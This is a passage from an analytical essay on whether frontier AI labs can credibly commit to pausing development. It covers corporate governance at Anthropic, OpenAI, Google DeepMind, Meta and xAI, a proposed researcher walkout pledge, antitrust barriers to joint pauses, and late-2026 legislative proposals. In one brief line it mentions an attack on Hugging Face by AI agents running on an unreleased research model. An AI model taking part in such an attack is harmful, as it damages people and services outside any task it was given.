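An empty seat could help Amodei even more. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written six weeks before the listing, one of the trust's four seats was vacant and the chief executive had the right to break ties. If that right survived the listing, Amodei could break a tie in a vote on whether to overrule him.

The founders can also get rid of the trust, but NPR reports that all seven must agree and that shareholders with voting rights must approve by majority vote. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described to NPR how founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the two groups together can overrule the trust. The unanimity requirement is a useful protection because a single founder who sided with the trustees could save the trust.

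Employees vote on such matters through a special class of shares. Mowshowitz says they receive these almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes would therefore tend to be those who had given up the most personal profit, which makes a repeat of 2023 somewhat less likely. They could still side with the founders out of loyalty or agreement.

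Changes to Anthropic's policy have made the trustees better informed. Since April they have been entitled to regular briefings, and they can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer. They may still need help judging what they hear. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, comes from global health, and the newest trustee, Chris Stubbs, is a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

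Outsiders can't fully check any of this because the agreement that governs the trust is secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. A rival would need to read those terms before it could rely on the trust.

The trust is not known to have overruled the founders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the trust and the founders had agreed on delaying Mythos, when they thought Anthropic was ahead. During the 2023 crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. His answer is even more likely to be right now that the founders hold a majority of ordinary votes, which also makes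 it less likely that the trustees could stop the company against the founders' will.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no independent board or trust above it. It belongs to Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, but the talks failed in 2021.

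In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might review and approve its response when a model reached a warning threshold. Two belong to Google DeepMind and one to Google as a whole. Google's executives can overrule them, and Alphabet's board can overrule the executives. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are above the board because their special shares have long given them just over half of Alphabet's votes.

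Alphabet could afford a long pause more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI, since it earns most of its money from advertising. But the head of Google DeepMind can't promise one on Alphabet's behalf. A rival would want the promise to come from Alphabet's chief executive, and preferably from its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, too.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls a majority of the votes through super-voting shares, a type of share described in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. xAI is now part of SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Elon Musk, with Anthropic's division of power among seven founders.

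Zuckerberg and Musk could each order a stop faster than anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI, without worrying that a board would dismiss them for it. But this also makes it hard for either to make a credible promise, because nobody inside his company could hold him to it.

### Who can change the rule

A promise to stop is weak if it is easy to amend, and at each of these companies, the people it is supposed to restrain can help amend it.

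| Company | Who decides on a long stop | Who can overrule them | Who can change the company's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The board | The same two propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or his delegate | The board, or the foundation's safety committee | Chief executive or his delegate, unless the board reverses the change |
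| Google DeepMind | Its executives, with Google's internal councils | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Google's executives |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody in practice | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Musk | Nobody in practice | Musk |

The trust's advice on changes to Anthropic's policy is not binding. The same policy gives the trust a veto over arguments about relative risk, so the board could remove that veto without the trust's consent. The trustees could respond by replacing some directors.

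Executives can often get around a rule without amending it. Anthropic's officer interprets the company's policy. The company can also revise the safety goals in its roadmap, though it says it will try not to lower them just because it has missed them. At OpenAI, executives judge whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic must publish any new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, which may give outsiders no warning. If a weaker rule could take effect only six months after publication, rivals could rely on the old one for at least that long, and the trustees would have time to object. The wait would work only if the board couldn't waive it, for the reason Schelling gave about the buyer's bet.

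### Staff who report or resign

Employees can restrain a company's leaders. Anthropic promises to share complete Risk Reports with staff who have regular security clearance, so many people could notice if the company hid something important from the public version. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and if they suspect the responsible scaling officer, they can go to a board member. The company investigates each reported breach and updates the board every quarter. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

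This procedure is for reporting violations of Anthropic's policy. If an employee thinks the company should stop but the policy doesn't require it to, there is no violation to report.

Some of those employees resign. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that he had found it hard to let values govern what people did there. Jacob Coxon, another researcher, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown as a response to Coxon.

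If so, Coxon achieved more by resigning than most researchers do by staying. But Amodei also had to respond to the Hugging Face attack, and he had been discussing slowdowns since at least January. The resignation probably affected the timing of what he wrote more than his views.

A resignation is convincing because the person gives up a well-paid job, but each person can do it only once. It also removes someone who might have reported a breach or argued for a stop, and leaves the decision to less worried colleagues. Jan Leike, a head of safety research at OpenAI and one of its main internal critics, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, and OpenAI carried on without him.

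Staff have the most power when they act together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to defeat the board. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion. If a long pause cut the share price by a fifth, those shares would lose about $46 billion in value. Many of these employees joined because they cared about safety, but voting or striking for a pause would go against their own financial interests.

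### A pledge to walk out together

A researcher who stops work alone will usually just be replaced. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online forum post, suggests a pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months, which would take effect only once at least N employees at every frontier developer had signed. Signatories could then take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

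The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. The proposal is to first survey researchers about what they might sign, then set up a secure website. Signatories would give their real names, which would stay secret unless the pledge took effect. Until then the public would see only a running total for each company, with the company's name hidden.

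This removes much of the risk of signing first. A researcher who would stop only if others did can say so without losing anything, which is what people in a stag hunt need. The totals might also influence governments before anyone walked out, because the signatories would be offering to give up far more than the July statement's signers did.

The threshold is hard to meet because each company must reach it separately. The post gives an example in which three companies have totals of 27, 98 and 125 people. If the threshold, N, were 100, all 250 people would keep working, because two of the companies had fallen short. The post's provisional list has seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that all seven would do so would be about 21%.

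A lower N would make a walkout more likely but smaller. One hundred people are less than 2% of Anthropic's staff, though losing the right hundred researchers could still delay a training run. Leaving out the companies with the fewest signatures would also make the threshold easier to reach, but those companies might then catch up. One commenter estimated that developers he considered untrustworthy, including Meta and xAI, were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need researchers at xAI to join.

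Checking signatures is difficult too. The website would have to confirm each signatory's employer without that employer finding out, and the author has found no way to do this without some risk. Weak checks would let outsiders inflate the totals, and if the names leaked, managers could dismiss the signatories before the pledge took effect.

Foreign researchers would risk more than their colleagues by walking out. Someone in the United States on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find another sponsor, so a researcher dismissed during a three-month walkout could have to leave the country before the walkout ended. The author cites data suggesting that about two thirds of top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere, though some now have permanent residence or citizenship. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal.

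Even if the pledge took effect, signatories would have a reason to break it. Once hundreds of colleagues had walked out, one more absence would add little to the slowdown but could end that person's career. The plan's only penalty for staying at work is the embarrassment of having the names published. A strike fund, or an employer's promise not to dismiss anyone who took part, would make the pledge easier to keep.

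The proposal also assumes that the companies can't make progress without these people. The commenter who made the estimate about Meta and xAI also suggested that capabilities might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might not be able to have a major effect for much longer. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the larger its share grows, the more work could continue during a strike.

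## Whether rivals may agree to stop, and what a law would change

American law allows an AI developer to pause on its own. But it could punish two rivals for agreeing to stop, even if the people in charge of both companies wanted to stop and had the authority to do it.

### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the Act only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means a court won't consider the rivals' reasons for making them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit how much each company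 produces.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause has the form of a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Customers pay more for a loaf when bakeries agree to bake less bread, but if AI companies agree to improve their models more slowly, subscribers pay the same price for a worse model than competition would have given them.

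The court's choice of legal test could decide the case. If it treated the pause as illegal in itself, the companies would lose once someone proved they had agreed to it. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges in such cases, and customers who sue successfully get three times their losses. If four companies sold $10 billion of subscriptions during a pause and a jury found that subscribers had overpaid by $1 billion, or 10% of that total, the damages would be $3 billion, and any one of the four might have to pay all of it.

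The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that four subscribers sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, alleging that his rivals' public support for it amounted to an illegal pact. The case looks weak because the companies' statements set no pace or date, and Google released four new models in the next ten weeks. This vagueness makes the endorsements useless to rivals, but it should help the companies in court.

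### Four versions of a joint pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how a joint pause might work. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and releasing it. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models, restrict access to any they already sell, and hold back related research. The developer of the failed model investigates and adds safeguards, and everyone resumes only after reaching a safety threshold.

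The scheme has four versions, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers, with penalties | The developers together | Considerable |
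| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Lower than for an agreement, but real |
| Pausing requirement | A law, with fines | A regulator | None |

Voluntary pausing is lawful because the developers haven't agreed to anything. Alaga and Schuett like it least of the options they consider, partly because developers that run their own tests can keep their models just below the danger threshold.

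Under a pausing agreement, developers would hire an outside tester, warn one another of failures and let an arbitrator settle disputes. A developer could still pay the penalty and keep training. Felstead thinks a court might well treat this kind of agreement as illegal in itself.

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising, because one organisation would apply the same tests to everyone and nobody could restart without its permission. They also hope a third party would avoid some of the antitrust problem. Felstead agrees that this version is easier to defend, particularly if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. But one company's failed test would still keep its rivals' products off the market.

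Separate contracts don't always protect companies from a charge of conspiracy. In 2015 an American appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers to raise e-book prices, even though it had signed a separate contract with each publisher. AI companies would have a more respectable purpose, but a plaintiff could describe their arrangement in much the same way.

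A pausing requirement avoids the problem because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with anybody.

Felstead sees a similar difficulty in OpenAI's promise, in its charter, to stop competing with a careful rival and help it. OpenAI could stop by itself, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help, and the two might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

### Credible terms as evidence of an agreement

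A developer that wants its rivals to rely on a joint pause will write down the terms, let the others check its work and accept a penalty for cheating. Felstead's central point is that these features also prove that an agreement exists and show its terms. A plaintiff could use the contract to show what the companies promised, and the evaluators' reports to show who stopped, when, and in response to what. The companies could weaken the case against them by leaving the terms vague, but then they could rely less on each other's promises.

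A court might also refuse to enforce the penalty, because American courts generally don't enforce promises that break the Sherman Act. In the opening section's example, the firm gets 10 by continuing and 4 by pausing, so a penalty of 7 for continuing makes pausing the better choice if the penalty is sure to be enforced. If the firm expects a judge to strike out the penalty, continuing is worth 10 again. If it also expects to be sued for keeping its promise, at a cost of 2, pausing is worth only 2.

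A company might avoid a joint pause even if it expected to win in court. Felstead expects the prospect of years of litigation to deter companies from some arrangements that judges would eventually allow.

### Whether safety is a defence

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had banned its members from competitive bidding, and argued that price competition would lead to poor work that endangered the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry couldn't defend a restraint by arguing that competition was too dangerous. A company defending a joint pause would have to avoid the same argument.

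David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks that is possible. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. If the industry expects 100 months of output but faces a 10% chance of a disaster that would wipe out all of it, its expected output is 90 months. A halt that removes two months of output but reduces the chance of disaster to 5% raises expected output to 95% of 98 months, or about 93.

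Put this way, the companies would be promising their customers more output in the long run, a much better argument under the Sherman Act than the engineers had. They would still need evidence for the 10% and the 5%, and they disagree about the danger. The calculation also counts only disasters that hurt the industry's own output. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no part in any sale, but a judge could just as easily say that protecting them is Congress's job.

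Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which rivals may accept limits that a legitimate joint project needs. Two companies building a shared monitoring system might agree not to run certain models until the system works. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers hurt themselves by calling for a slowdown, when they could have called for joint safety protocols that would lead to slower releases.

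The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly argues that a court would view companies more favorably if they fund safety research together and each set their own timetable than if they agree to slow down. This is sensible legal advice, but a company that sets its own timetable hasn't promised its rivals anything about when it will stop.

Rivals can also be penalized for agreeing to be no safer than they have to be. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion, according to Clubic, after they had worked together on cleaner emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that adopted a joint safety standard would need to leave each member free to exceed it.

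### Guidance or an exemption

American officials published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and had issued none by July.

In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader exemption that would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown. The difference matters because companies can discuss an attack on their systems without limiting anyone's output.

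Officials have mostly resisted an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks genuine safety work doesn't need an exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it.

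Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that nobody had asked for a meeting by 17 September. Two days earlier, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks. The companies evidently felt able to do some safety work together without legal advice from the government.

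Woodward was considering an update to a 2014 statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq points out that this approach doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which is the question a joint pause raises.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted in November opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent officials from accepting any loss of competition in exchange for safety.

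A letter would reassure companies somewhat, but it wouldn't bind customers or state attorneys general, who could still sue. It would be a decent basis for sharing incident reports but a poor one for promising a six-month halt. A pause that affected European customers would also have to comply with EU competition law, and Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that EU regulators may not be sympathetic.

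Rivals can, however, lobby together for a law. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that companies may jointly seek rules that would reduce competition between them.

### What a statute would add

A law that reduces the gain from racing can give a company reason to pause even if it doesn't trust its rivals. In the opening section's prisoner's dilemma, where racing gains each company 1, a fine of 2 with a 60% chance of discovery would cost a racing company 1.2 on average, so each would do better to pause. Each company would only have to believe that the government will enforce the fine, not that its rival will keep a promise.

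A statute would also cover developers that oppose a coordinated slowdown, such as Meta, and companies couldn't amend it themselves the way Anthropic amended its own policy. Felstead calls a law from Congress the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem but the least likely in the near term.

But governments can change their minds too, as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example does when it builds the dams. Congress could repeal a halt once it became expensive, or a president could decline to enforce it. A law makes a promise to stop more credible only if companies expect the law to last until they have to obey it.

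### What present law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not empower the state to order developers to stop training.

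SB 53 therefore mostly holds companies to their own published policies. If a company's framework contained a promise to pause, breaking that promise could lead to a fine. But $1 million is trivial compared with the roughly $15 billion that a six-week delay might cost Anthropic's shareholders, by the earlier estimate. A developer can also reduce its legal risk by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and left mainly publishing and reporting requirements. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

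The EU's AI Act gives officials more power. It requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

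This could well persuade a company to take a model off the European market. But the Commission would have much less control over a developer that trained a model in California and used it only there. Even if the Commission kept Europeans from buying the model, the developer could still use it to build a successor.

The United States has no comparable federal law for frontier models. On 3 December the Justice Department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

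### A stop that the government ordered

The Trump administration has nevertheless stopped developers from offering models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

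Anthropic and OpenAI held back here without having promised to. The government also restricted both leading rivals within about two months, so neither could take full advantage of the other's delay. It used powers it already had, which suggests that some government action doesn't have to wait for Congress.

But the suspension cut off customers, and Nolan doesn't mention either company having to stop training. The government also acted with few published rules. Developers can't tell from these cases what would trigger another suspension or end it, so no company can plan a pause assuming its rivals will have to join.

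### The proposals of late 2026

Amodei's proposed law would give officials power over training, which they now lack. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his five principles would require a frontier developer to assess the risks each time it started training a new model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine its models, and regulators could block a release, internal use or training. Embedded evaluators would check that the company followed the rules.

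His remaining two principles deal with speed. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Developers also couldn't train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until their safety measures had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power, but he would have a body such as CAISSI, a federal agency, set the thresholds.

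The waiting period is much easier to enforce than the thresholds because it is a set length of time. Its weak point is the phrase "much more capable". If the rule applied only to improvements of 20% or more, a developer could double its models' capability through five improvements of 15% each without having to wait.

Under a stricter version from AI Futures Project, developers would have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. Another of its options would require them to use 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so a company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would be helping its competitors.

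The group would most prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, if officials could run it well. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. The group admits that a 1% monthly risk is enormous by the standards of aviation, but proposes it because it thinks an unrestrained race would be worse.

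Altman and Brockman want to limit how far a superintelligence may surpass humans, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. According to UA.News, a company would have to show that it had controlled the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next, and the first test would be whether people could monitor what the model was doing. Altman and Brockman don't say what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. As it stands, their proposal is closer to an if-then commitment than to a law.

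They would measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives the correct next piece a one in eight chance on average has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers calculate it in different ways. Suppose two models predict a whole passage equally well, but the first divides it into 100 pieces and the second into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 4. A legal limit would therefore need a standard way to calculate perplexity. The measure might also miss skills that models gain through reinforcement learning, which can make them better at tasks without making them better at predicting text.

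Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A permanent ban avoids any argument about when to restart. But officials would have to judge, before a model is built, whether it would be too powerful for humans to control, and developers would dispute those judgments just as they dispute safety thresholds.

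Anthropic's leaked draft would let a court halt a model only if disaster were imminent, so it is far weaker than either this ban or the law Amodei described a few weeks later.

Others would regulate only the release of models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI developers to drug companies, which it says can experiment freely but need approval before they sell a drug. In fact, drug companies also need permission before they test a new drug on people. Regulating only releases would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company. It also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

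### Capture, enforcement and China

Critics suspect that the leading companies want the government to protect them from competition. David Sacks called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse". The objection is strongest against an exemption, which would let the companies set the pace themselves. Under a statute, officials would set it, and courts could review what they did. The lawyer for the subscribers who sued also wants AI to be safe, but he objects to private companies settling the terms among themselves.

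Companies can influence a statute too, as Anthropic tried to do with its draft. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, in UA.News, that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI is public. Public attention makes capture harder at the start, but it offers little protection once an agency begins meeting the same few companies every week.

A strict law may also be badly enforced. Mowshowitz supports compulsory testing and audits but says that Amodei hasn't explained how they would be enforced. AI Futures Project worries that officials might use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they disliked. It notes that a limit on computing power is harder to abuse because it applies to every company equally. The summer's suspensions followed few published rules, so this resistance to abuse is a good reason to prefer a crude limit to a sophisticated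 one.

President Trump is the most immediate obstacle to a federal law, since Congress would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". Yet his administration has suspended models, backed outside evaluators and set up a hotline with China. It seems willing to restrain particular models for security reasons, but not to slow the whole industry.

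Chinese state media object for a different reason. *China Daily* compared the Americans' proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Chinese officials have some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei calls for a slowdown while also supporting tighter controls on chip exports to China. Those controls may protect the American lead for long enough to let American developers halt without falling behind, but they also make it harder to persuade China to join a halt.

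Congress could try to satisfy the President by letting a halt lapse if Chinese developers came within, say, three months of the American frontier. Officials would then have to measure the gap, and every American company that wanted to resume training would have a reason to tell them the gap was shrinking.
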